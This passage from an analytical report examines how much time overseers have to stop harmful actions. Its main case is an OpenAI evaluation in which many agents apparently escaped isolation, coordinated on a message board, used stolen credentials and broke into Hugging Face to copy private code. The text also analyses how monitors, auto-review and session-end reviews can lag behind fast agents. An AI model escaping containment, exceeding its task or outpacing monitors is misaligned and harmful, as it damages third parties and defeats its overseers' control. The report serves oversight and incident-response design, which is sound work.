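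Somebody would still have had to act on an earlier alert, so OpenAI's new rule for staff may matter more than the monitors. Under the rule, staff should pause the activity that set off a top-priority alert unless they can show that the alert is false. The activity on 27 June was real, so they could not have shown this, and the rule would have required them to pause the run if the alert had counted as top-priority.

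### How much the early signals revealed

The early signals showed that agents were misusing an internal service and getting onto the internet, but did not reveal a target, so it would be unfair to conclude that OpenAI had 46 days' warning of an attack on Hugging Face. Some agents had used strangers' credentials to create files on Hugging Face on 26 May, but OpenAI found no evidence connecting this with the July intrusion. The alert on 27 June was also easy to misread, because an agent scanning a network during a hacking test can look like it is doing its job.

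Stopping the June run would not have prevented the intrusion either, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face came from runs that OpenAI started on or after 7 July. To prevent it, OpenAI had to find and close the ways out before it launched those runs. It tried to on 5 and 6 July, but the agents found another way out.

The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, claims more than OpenAI did. OpenAI's technical report says only that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The shorter article OpenAI published the same day uses "should" instead of "could", which is a stronger admission but still doesn't claim that the response would have worked.

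Still, it was possible to see that agents were using the internet without permission, even without knowing their target. That was a good reason to keep the evaluations stopped until OpenAI understood how the agents had got out. The 46 days allowed time to investigate this general danger, but by the strict definition, the window for this particular theft opened later.

### Thirteen hours

The intrusion is also the strongest evidence for the machine-speed view. According to OpenAI, the agents took under 13 hours to go from running code on a single Hugging Face server to having administrator-level control in several groups of servers. People familiar with the intrusion told Bloomberg that a skilled human would have needed weeks. OpenAI now calls for safeguards that "operate at the speed of the AI agents themselves".

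Much of this speed came from the number of agents. METR found that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. When one agent found a way in, others could copy it within hours. Hugging Face's reconstruction, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, an average of fewer than three a minute, although there were probably more that Hugging Face could not recover. A person could type commands at that rate, but could not keep it up for four and a half days without sleep while also pursuing dozens of other leads.

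The agents' speed shortened the last part of the window, after they had reached Hugging Face, but this made little difference for OpenAI. The agents copied four private code repositories from Hugging Face at 00:50 on 13 July, a little over 15 days after the June alert. If people had carried out the intrusion and needed three weeks rather than two days, OpenAI would have had about 34 days to act on the alert. Fifteen days was already long enough for a response measured in hours, and more time would not have helped while staff believed that the run could continue.

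Hugging Face could not see what had happened inside OpenAI. The first secrets leaked from one of its servers at 04:38 on Saturday 11 July. If its monitoring could have recognised this leak, the company had about 44 hours to respond before the agents copied the repositories. METR reports that Hugging Face locked the remaining agents out on 13 July, and the last action in Hugging Face's reconstruction came at 14:14 that day. The response therefore took about 58 hours from the first leak.

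A response within 58 hours would have been fast enough against a human team that needed weeks, but the agents' speed made it too slow, as the machine-speed view predicts. Even so, Hugging Face could have saved the code by responding 14 hours sooner, which would have required somebody to act on Sunday. Hugging Face writes in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it has since improved its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

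Faster agents could make that insufficient. If the agents' speed had determined the length of all 44 hours, agents ten times as fast would leave Hugging Face 4.4 hours, still enough for a person on call. Agents a hundred times as fast would leave 27 minutes, and Hugging Face would probably need a system that cut off access automatically. The real window would shrink less, because the agents spent some of the time waiting for servers and other services.

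Automation was already necessary to handle the volume. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board in about five days. Reading each for ten seconds would take a person 194 hours. METR's investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI models, which made errors that sometimes went unnoticed for a while. Hugging Face also used AI models to sort its security alerts and to analyse the attack afterwards. It says the analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

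The commercial models that Hugging Face first tried for that analysis refused to process the attackers' commands, because their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. This caused an unexpected delay. The company switched to a model it could run on its own computers, and now advises others to have one ready before an attack.

Stopping the agents did not require reading all their messages, because they were supposed to work in isolation and a single message from one to another showed that the isolation had failed. Three hours after the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted more than a thousand messages. Hugging Face's first secrets leaked more than two days later.

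### Keys that Hugging Face could replace and copies it could not recall

Hugging Face could undo much of what the agents did. It revoked the stolen credentials, rebuilt the servers they had taken over and fixed the flaws they had used. The agents had also proposed a change to the company's private software, but the proposal was closed before the change became part of the product.

Besides the four repositories, the agents took private test data, including a 731-megabyte file. With outgoing traffic limited to 13 Mbit/s, stealing a terabyte of model weights would take a week, but copying that file would have taken only seven and a half minutes. Hugging Face said the only customer content accessed was five datasets that appeared to relate to hacking tests.

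OpenAI can delete the copies it knows about. But the agents also passed some private data through public pages on Hugging Face, where outsiders might have found it. The agents had encrypted part of this data, which lowers the risk. Hugging Face can replace any passwords in the stolen code and fix weaknesses that someone with the code might exploit, but it cannot make the code secret again.

At 20:18 on 11 July, the agents obtained a key to Hugging Face's internal network. They used it to join the network at 22:59 the next day and copied the code repositories less than two hours later. Hugging Face could have closed this route by replacing the key in the almost 27 hours before the agents used it, although they might have found another.

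A stolen credential is easy to revoke only once somebody knows it has been stolen. The longer the theft goes unnoticed, the more chances the thief has to use the credential to do harm that can't be undone.

### A review that starts when the session ends

In March 2026, OpenAI stated that it reviewed its agents' internal coding sessions within 30 minutes of completion. Because this limit is measured from the end of the session rather than from the first detectable step, the response to that step can take longer than half an hour.

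Suppose an agent does something harmful ten minutes into a session. If the session lasts 20 minutes, the review finishes at most 40 minutes after the harmful step. If it lasts six hours, the delay can reach 6 hours and 20 minutes. If it lasts three days, the delay can exceed 72 hours, longer than the 44 hours Hugging Face had. METR reports that many of the agents in the July evaluations ran for several days.

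The delay is likely to be longest for the agents that most need watching. An agent gets reviewed after it finishes, but one that cannot solve its task keeps going and may try increasingly drastic methods. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the message board when it allowed them more reasoning.

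Reviewing a long session in pieces would solve this problem. If the monitor examined each half hour of work within the next 30 minutes, it would reach any harmful step within an hour of it happening, however long the session lasted. The 30 minutes in OpenAI's newer target start when its monitoring flags something concerning, so staff no longer have to wait for the agent to finish. How soon they learn of a harmful step still depends on how quickly the monitoring detects it.

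### Whether the usual safeguards would have caught it

OpenAI says the safeguards it uses for customers would have flagged the activity as unsafe. These include filters that detect dangerous hacking requests and an "auto-review" in which a second model checks certain actions before the agent carries them out. The auto-review flagged most of the dangerous actions in each incident record that OpenAI tested it on. In another experiment, the standard instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its products made agents more than a hundred times less likely to attack systems outside their task.

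The auto-review is the most promising of these because it is a blocking review, so a faster agent has no advantage. But OpenAI calls the results preliminary and doesn't report how often it would have stopped harmless work. An agent can also try again after a refusal, so catching most of the dangerous actions may not be enough.

The filters are weaker evidence. The agents' assigned task was to hack a program, so a filter that flags hacking would also have flagged much of their legitimate work. OpenAI had turned the filters off to measure what the models could do without them.

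If a hundredfold reduction applied evenly to the 700 agents that joined the attack, seven would still remain. Those seven might have achieved much less without the others' help, but a single agent found the first working Hugging Face credentials.

METR did not check any of this, so when both reports came out on 26 August, OpenAI's claim rested on its own tests. METR's investigators had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, and had agreed with the company on a scope that did not include testing the safeguards. They thought the filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions.

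## What the cases share and where they differ

The table lists ten situations from the earlier cases, roughly from shortest window to longest. In the trading rows, the "agent" is a conventional program.

| Case | First detectable step | Point of no return | Window | What sets its length | Agent-paced part | Review that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion without an undo period | Delete command | Provider erases the data | Near zero | Provider's software | None | Blocking, or no permission to delete |
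| Stop-loss chain reaction, 2010 | Price nears the stop-loss orders | Exchange executes them | Near zero | Speed of the exchange and the trading programs | Most | Automatic blocking |
| Instant euro payment | Payment order | Money arrives | 10 seconds at most | Payment system | None | Blocking |
| Knight Capital after the opening | First faulty trade | None, as losses accumulate | 44 seconds to keep the loss to $7.5 million | Rate of trading | Nearly all | Automatic limit on total trading |
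| Railway's caching error | Update goes live | None, as disclosures accumulate | Depends on the tolerable harm | Number of visitors | None | Automatic test and reversal |
| Knight before the opening | First error email | Market opens | 89 minutes | Opening hour | None | Person on call |
| Copying 1 terabyte of weights at 1 Gbit/s | First outbound byte | Last outbound byte | 2.2 hours | File size and bandwidth | None | Automatic cut-off, or a very quick team |
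| Intrusion into Hugging Face | First secrets leak | Agents copy private code | 44 hours | Agents' work and servers' delays | Much of it | Person on call every day |
| Deletion with an undo period | Delete command | Provider erases the data | 48 hours | Undo period | None | After the fact |
| Duplicate ACH payment | Payment settles | Reversal deadline | Five banking days | Network's rules | None | Daily check after the fact |

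The windows for Knight's emails and the Hugging Face intrusion assume monitoring that the companies may not have had.

### Where the agent's speed changed the outcome

In three of the ten rows, a faster agent or program would have left less time to react. Knight's router would have lost money faster, the stop-loss orders would have triggered one another sooner, and the agents inside Hugging Face would have reached the private code earlier. In the other seven rows, networks, opening hours, payment rules, website visitors or storage providers determined how much time there was. The proportion means little, because a different choice of cases would change it.

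Speed also mattered through volume, since OpenAI's agents wrote more messages than people could read in time, even though the window lasted days.

Where speed did shorten the window, an automatic limit was sometimes a better answer than a faster monitor. If Knight had connected its $2 million position limit to the router, a router ten times as fast would still have stopped at about the same position. With a person in charge of stopping it, the loss would have been about ten times as large. Faster selling could not have got past CME's stop logic either. An intrusion is harder to limit this way because each step may use a different permission and there is no obvious total to cap, so response time mattered more at Hugging Face.

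### A 30-minute review in each case

An organisation that always completes its response within 30 minutes of the first detectable step would act in time for Knight's emails, the copying of the weights, the intrusion into Hugging Face, the deletion with an undo period and the duplicate payment. It would be too late for the deletion without an undo period, the stop-loss orders and the instant payment.

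Intervening after 30 minutes would have reduced the two harms that grew over time. Knight would have lost about $306 million at its average rate, instead of more than $460 million. Railway's error lasted 52 minutes, so ending it after 30 would have prevented about 42% of the disclosures if they occurred at a steady rate.

If 30 minutes is only the average response time, and response times are exponentially distributed, the organisation would miss Knight's 89-minute deadline 5% of the time and respond after the weight transfer had ended 1.2% of the time. It would almost never miss the windows of two days or more.

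The starting point of the 30 minutes also matters. If they begin when the agent's session ends, a review catches the weight theft in time only if the session ends within 103 minutes of the first outbound byte.

If the same 30-minute review blocked the action until it was finished, it would be enough for the deletion and the instant payment. The ten-second limit on an instant payment begins when the bank receives the order, so a company can check the order for half an hour before sending it. Knight's staff could not have approved 4 million trades one by one, and an exchange has to execute orders continuously, so these cases need a program to do the blocking instead of human review.

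### Choosing the form of review

The cases suggest that the right kind of oversight depends on how long the window is. If it is near zero, a reviewer has to check the action beforehand, or the company has to remove the agent's permission to take it. Removing the permission is better when the agent doesn't need it, as with the PocketOS agent, which could delete a production database while working on a test system. If the window lasts minutes, a program should stop the agent, and a person should then decide whether to let it continue. If it lasts hours or days, people can usually investigate before they decide.

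How long a window people need to respond in time depends on the team. A team that responds in 30 minutes on average needs about three and a half hours to be late only once in a thousand times, and one that averages two hours needs almost 14 hours. Copying the weights takes 2.2 hours, which is therefore too short for most teams to rely on, and a program that cuts the connection automatically would be safer.

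Asking people to decide in seconds is a poor substitute for an automatic stop. In *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, an operator has time to read an AI system's confidence score before approving a strike, but not to ask whether the system has linked a radio signal to the wrong ship. According to the article, people become more likely to trust machine outputs uncritically as they have less time to decide.

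ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) proposes that US law guarantee people at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Five seconds may prevent a reflexive click, but it is hardly enough time to check the evidence.

With long windows, the problem is instead that operators may lack practice. An engineer who has two days to restore a database but has never restored one may need most of that time to learn how. Mitchell and colleagues draw on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. The more a system does by itself, the less its operators practise, so they are least prepared when they have to step in. Experienced programmers who oversee coding agents, for example, assume that code is correct once it passes its automatic tests. Mitchell and colleagues recommend training people to recognise fatigue, rotating them to protect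 their attention, and making sure they keep practising the tasks they supervise.

The length of the window determines how soon a check must happen, but not whether it is worth doing. For irreversible payments of a fraction of a cent, a limit on total spending is enough.

### Reacting faster or lengthening the window

If all times are fixed, adding an hour to the window gains as much time as cutting an hour from the response. If response times vary exponentially, the chance of being late depends on the ratio of the window to the average response time. Halving the bandwidth in the weight example doubles the window to 4.4 hours and reduces the chance of being late from 1.2% to about 0.01%. Halving the team's average response time to 15 minutes reduces that chance by the same amount.

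Halving the bandwidth may require only a change of settings, provided customers' traffic still fits through the link, while halving the response time may require staff who are awake all night. When the window is near zero, an undo period like Railway's helps more than any improvement in response time.

A longer window also remains useful when agents get faster, unless they find a quicker route to an irreversible outcome. A company that instead sped up its response to match this year's agent may have to speed it up again for a faster one.

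But a company can't always lengthen the window. It can't control how long an attacker takes, although extra barriers may slow the attack. When harm accumulates, there is no deadline for the company to postpone.

OpenAI is using both remedies after the July intrusion. It is developing a tool that lets responders halt evaluations across the company by type of agent or task. The tool should shorten the last part of the response, but it would have made no difference on 27 June, when staff decided that the run could continue.

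OpenAI is also restricting outgoing connections through several independent layers of controls, which work even if staff misjudge an alert. But it had also isolated its agents before July, and they escaped through a software service they could still use. The new plan therefore includes alarms for attempts to get around the restrictions, and people will still have to respond to those alarms.

### The cost of delays, false alarms and stops

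People who propose more review often leave out its cost. In a letter to The Business Times, *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB cites a McKinsey finding about a bank's customer-service agent. Human oversight made up 70 to 75% of the agent's variable costs, and computing 20 to 25%. If the cost of oversight is proportional to the number of reviews, halving the reviews would cut variable costs by more than a third. Pan wants banks to keep the checkpoints that catch serious problems or change decisions, and some they need for audits.

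These figures measure what oversight cost, but not the losses it prevented. If one deletion in a thousand is a mistake that costs $100,000, the expected loss is $100 per deletion. A review that costs $20, including the delay, then pays for itself if it catches at least a fifth of the mistakes. An undo period could cost even less because it doesn't delay anyone's work.

For an automatic stop, let C be the cost of stopping the agent needlessly and H the harm that a justified stop prevents. If p is the probability that the alarm is real, stopping is worthwhile when

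p > C/(C + H)

Knight would have saved about $409 million by disconnecting its router after five minutes. Even if disconnecting had cost $1 million in lost business, it would have been worthwhile if the chance of a serious fault exceeded about one in 400. A company that can restart an agent at little cost should therefore accept many false stops to prevent one disaster.

This reasoning fails when the stop itself causes serious harm. An agent moving customer records to a new database may leave some customers in neither database if a monitor halts it halfway. If a needless stop would do as much damage as the fault, stopping makes sense only when the fault is more likely than not. Designers can reduce the damage from a needless stop by giving the agent safe points to stop, such as after each complete batch of records.

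A hasty repair can do more harm than stopping the system. Knight's staff spread the fault to all eight servers while trying to fix it. Disconnecting the whole router would have been blunter, but they could have predicted its effect.

### When nobody answers

A system also needs a rule for when it asks for approval and nobody responds. In an article for West Point's Modern War Institute, Burak Oktenli argues that an autonomous weapon should wait for a limited time before a high-stakes action, then abort if no authorisation arrives. If the system acts unless somebody objects, any action it completes before a person can intervene is taken without authority, even though the commander remains responsible for it.

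Oktenli proposes letting a system gather more sensor data or change position by itself, but requiring a person's explicit approval for a strike that risks irreversible harm. He does not want to slow every action to human speed, because an enemy might not do the same. He wants a separate mechanism to enforce the approval rule, because an adversary who can mislead the AI model might also persuade it that it has permission. His article gives reasons for this design but no test of it.

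When a reviewer is too slow, the default outcome determines whom the delay harms. In the simulation of Brazil's payment system, payments went through if no analyst had decided in time, so an overworked analyst in effect approved them. If the payments had lapsed instead, honest customers would have borne much of the harm.

When inaction is the default, the company can also give managers longer to answer. Suppose a purchase order lapses after ten minutes without an answer, and managers' response times are exponentially distributed with a mean of five minutes. About 14% of orders would lapse. If the system waited 20 minutes, only 1.8% would lapse, and no bad order could go through during the wait.

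Inaction is dangerous when the harm is already on its way, as when an air-defence system waits for approval while a missile approaches. ARI's proposed five-second minimum therefore exempts time-critical defensive systems. According to the Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, human approval assumes a working communications link, an operator with attention to spare and enough time to decide, and the war in Ukraine has undermined all three assumptions. The article proposes that commanders decide in advance how much autonomy each certified system may have in a given area and for a given period. They would make that judgement before any missile is in the air, much as EU banks now check customers against sanctions lists in advance rather than while an instant payment is waiting.

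The same problem arises in everyday work. TechRadar's *Why "I approve" can become the most dangerous button in enterprise AI* describes an agent that finds and repairs a network fault at two in the morning. If the agent had to wait for staff to arrive and approve the repair, the fault would last all night. In computer security, The Cipher Brief's *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed* cites a 2025 warning by Bruce Schneier, Heather Adkins and Gadi Evron that AI systems may come to attack faster than any human defender can respond.

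In both cases, the better default is the option that people can more easily reverse later. A program can disconnect a server that seems to be under attack, because staff can reconnect it, but it should not wipe the server. Air defence is harder because neither firing nor holding fire is reversible. A missile that hits a city does lasting damage, and so does an interceptor that hits an airliner, so someone has to set the conditions for firing in advance.

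### Reporting before anyone has confirmed harm

Authorities outside a company can help only after they learn of an incident. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) examine which incidents a reporting rule would bring to authorities' attention. They developed eight criteria that assessors apply in sequence.

1. Whether AI helped cause the incident.
2. Whether a legal exclusion applies, for example for military uses.
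3. Whether it belongs to a short list that needs immediate escalation, namely help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of model weights, or a developer's loss of control.
4. Whether it shares a cause with earlier incidents, so that assessors should judge them together.
5. What kind of harm occurred and how severe it was.
6. Whether containing it requires several countries to cooperate.
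7. Whether permanent damage in one country affects others.
8. Whether a near miss revealed a weakness that other systems may share.

Assessors use the criteria to decide whether to escalate an incident for international coordination, send an alert so that others can share information or offer support, or discard it. Gomez and colleagues applied the criteria to ten incidents, mostly real and documented. Five met the criteria for escalation, including a state-sponsored spying campaign that used Anthropic's Claude Code. Two met the criteria for an alert, including one in which security researchers took less than three minutes to get into an exposed database with 1.5 million access tokens for an online agent platform. The assessors discarded the other three, including an alleged plot to use the poison ricin in which nobody had confirmed that AI played a part.

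Ten incidents are a small sample, and Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that other assessors might judge some of them differently. Their objection to current law depends less on the sample. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, mostly require a company to report an incident only after harm has occurred. According to an analysis of the California bill by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, a theft of model weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". Gomez and colleagues quote a version that adds property damage but still requires harm.

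When model weights are stolen, a response that begins only after someone is injured comes too late, because the copy was completed long before. The developer may see the files leave but can't see what the thief does with them on another computer, and it may never learn that its model was involved in the injury. The people who see the injury may not know about the theft.

Gomez and colleagues would require a report before harm occurs if there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single party can see both the danger and its consequences. They compare this with international health rules, under which a country must report a single case of smallpox.

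Even a rule with an earlier trigger needs a suitable deadline. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that large developers have 15 days from discovery to report a critical safety incident, or less time if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or injury. A thief could copy a terabyte over a 1 Gbit/s link about 160 times in 15 days.

*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would require AI providers to state in advance why a model does not threaten national security. They would have to notify the government within 24 hours of discovering any event that weakens one of these claims, whether or not it had caused harm. Notice within 24 hours would still come too late to stop the copying, but it could help investigators find the outside server before the thief makes more copies.

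If OpenAI had claimed that its agents could not reach the internet, what its staff saw in late May, 46 days before the intrusion, would have weakened that claim. But the proposal concerns models that a company is about to deploy, so it might not cover an internal research model like the one behind most of the intrusion.

Early reporting also produces false alarms, which is a reason to keep the list of triggers short. It suits sudden events better than harm that builds up gradually. At its peak, the Grok chatbot's image generator produced about 6,700 sexualised images an hour of people who had not consented. Gomez and colleagues note that an assessor might rate each image as only moderately severe. For continuing harms, they propose that companies agree on common definitions, measure the normal rate and report when it rises beyond a set tolerance. Banks already monitor fraud losses this way.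 A low tolerance leads to earlier reports, but companies may still treat a rate that is already too high as normal.

### What the public cases cannot show

Most of the cases became public because something went wrong. If someone at Knight had read the emails and taken the faulty server out of service, there would have been no penalty and probably no published account. The cases can show how a response failed, but not how often responses that take the same amount of time succeed.

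Suppose one company responds to incidents in 30 minutes and fails to stop 1% of 2,000, while another takes ten hours and fails to stop 20% of 100. Each has 20 failures, so a reader who knows only about the failures would conclude that the two companies are equally good at stopping incidents, although the slower one is twenty times as likely to fail in any given incident.

Some failures are missing too, because nobody noticed them or the company kept them quiet. Gomez and colleagues point out that developers hold most of the data on early warning signs and have the least incentive to report them. The FBI's figures on frozen payments are better evidence because they include successes as well as failures. But the overall share of money frozen, 58%, doesn't measure how much less a victim recovers after waiting another day.

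Aviation authorities investigate near misses without assigning blame, but no binding rule on AI requires companies to report near misses, according to Gomez and colleagues. To learn how often a 30-minute response is fast enough, companies would have to record when the first detectable step, the alert, the decision and the stop occurred in every incident, including those that caused no loss.
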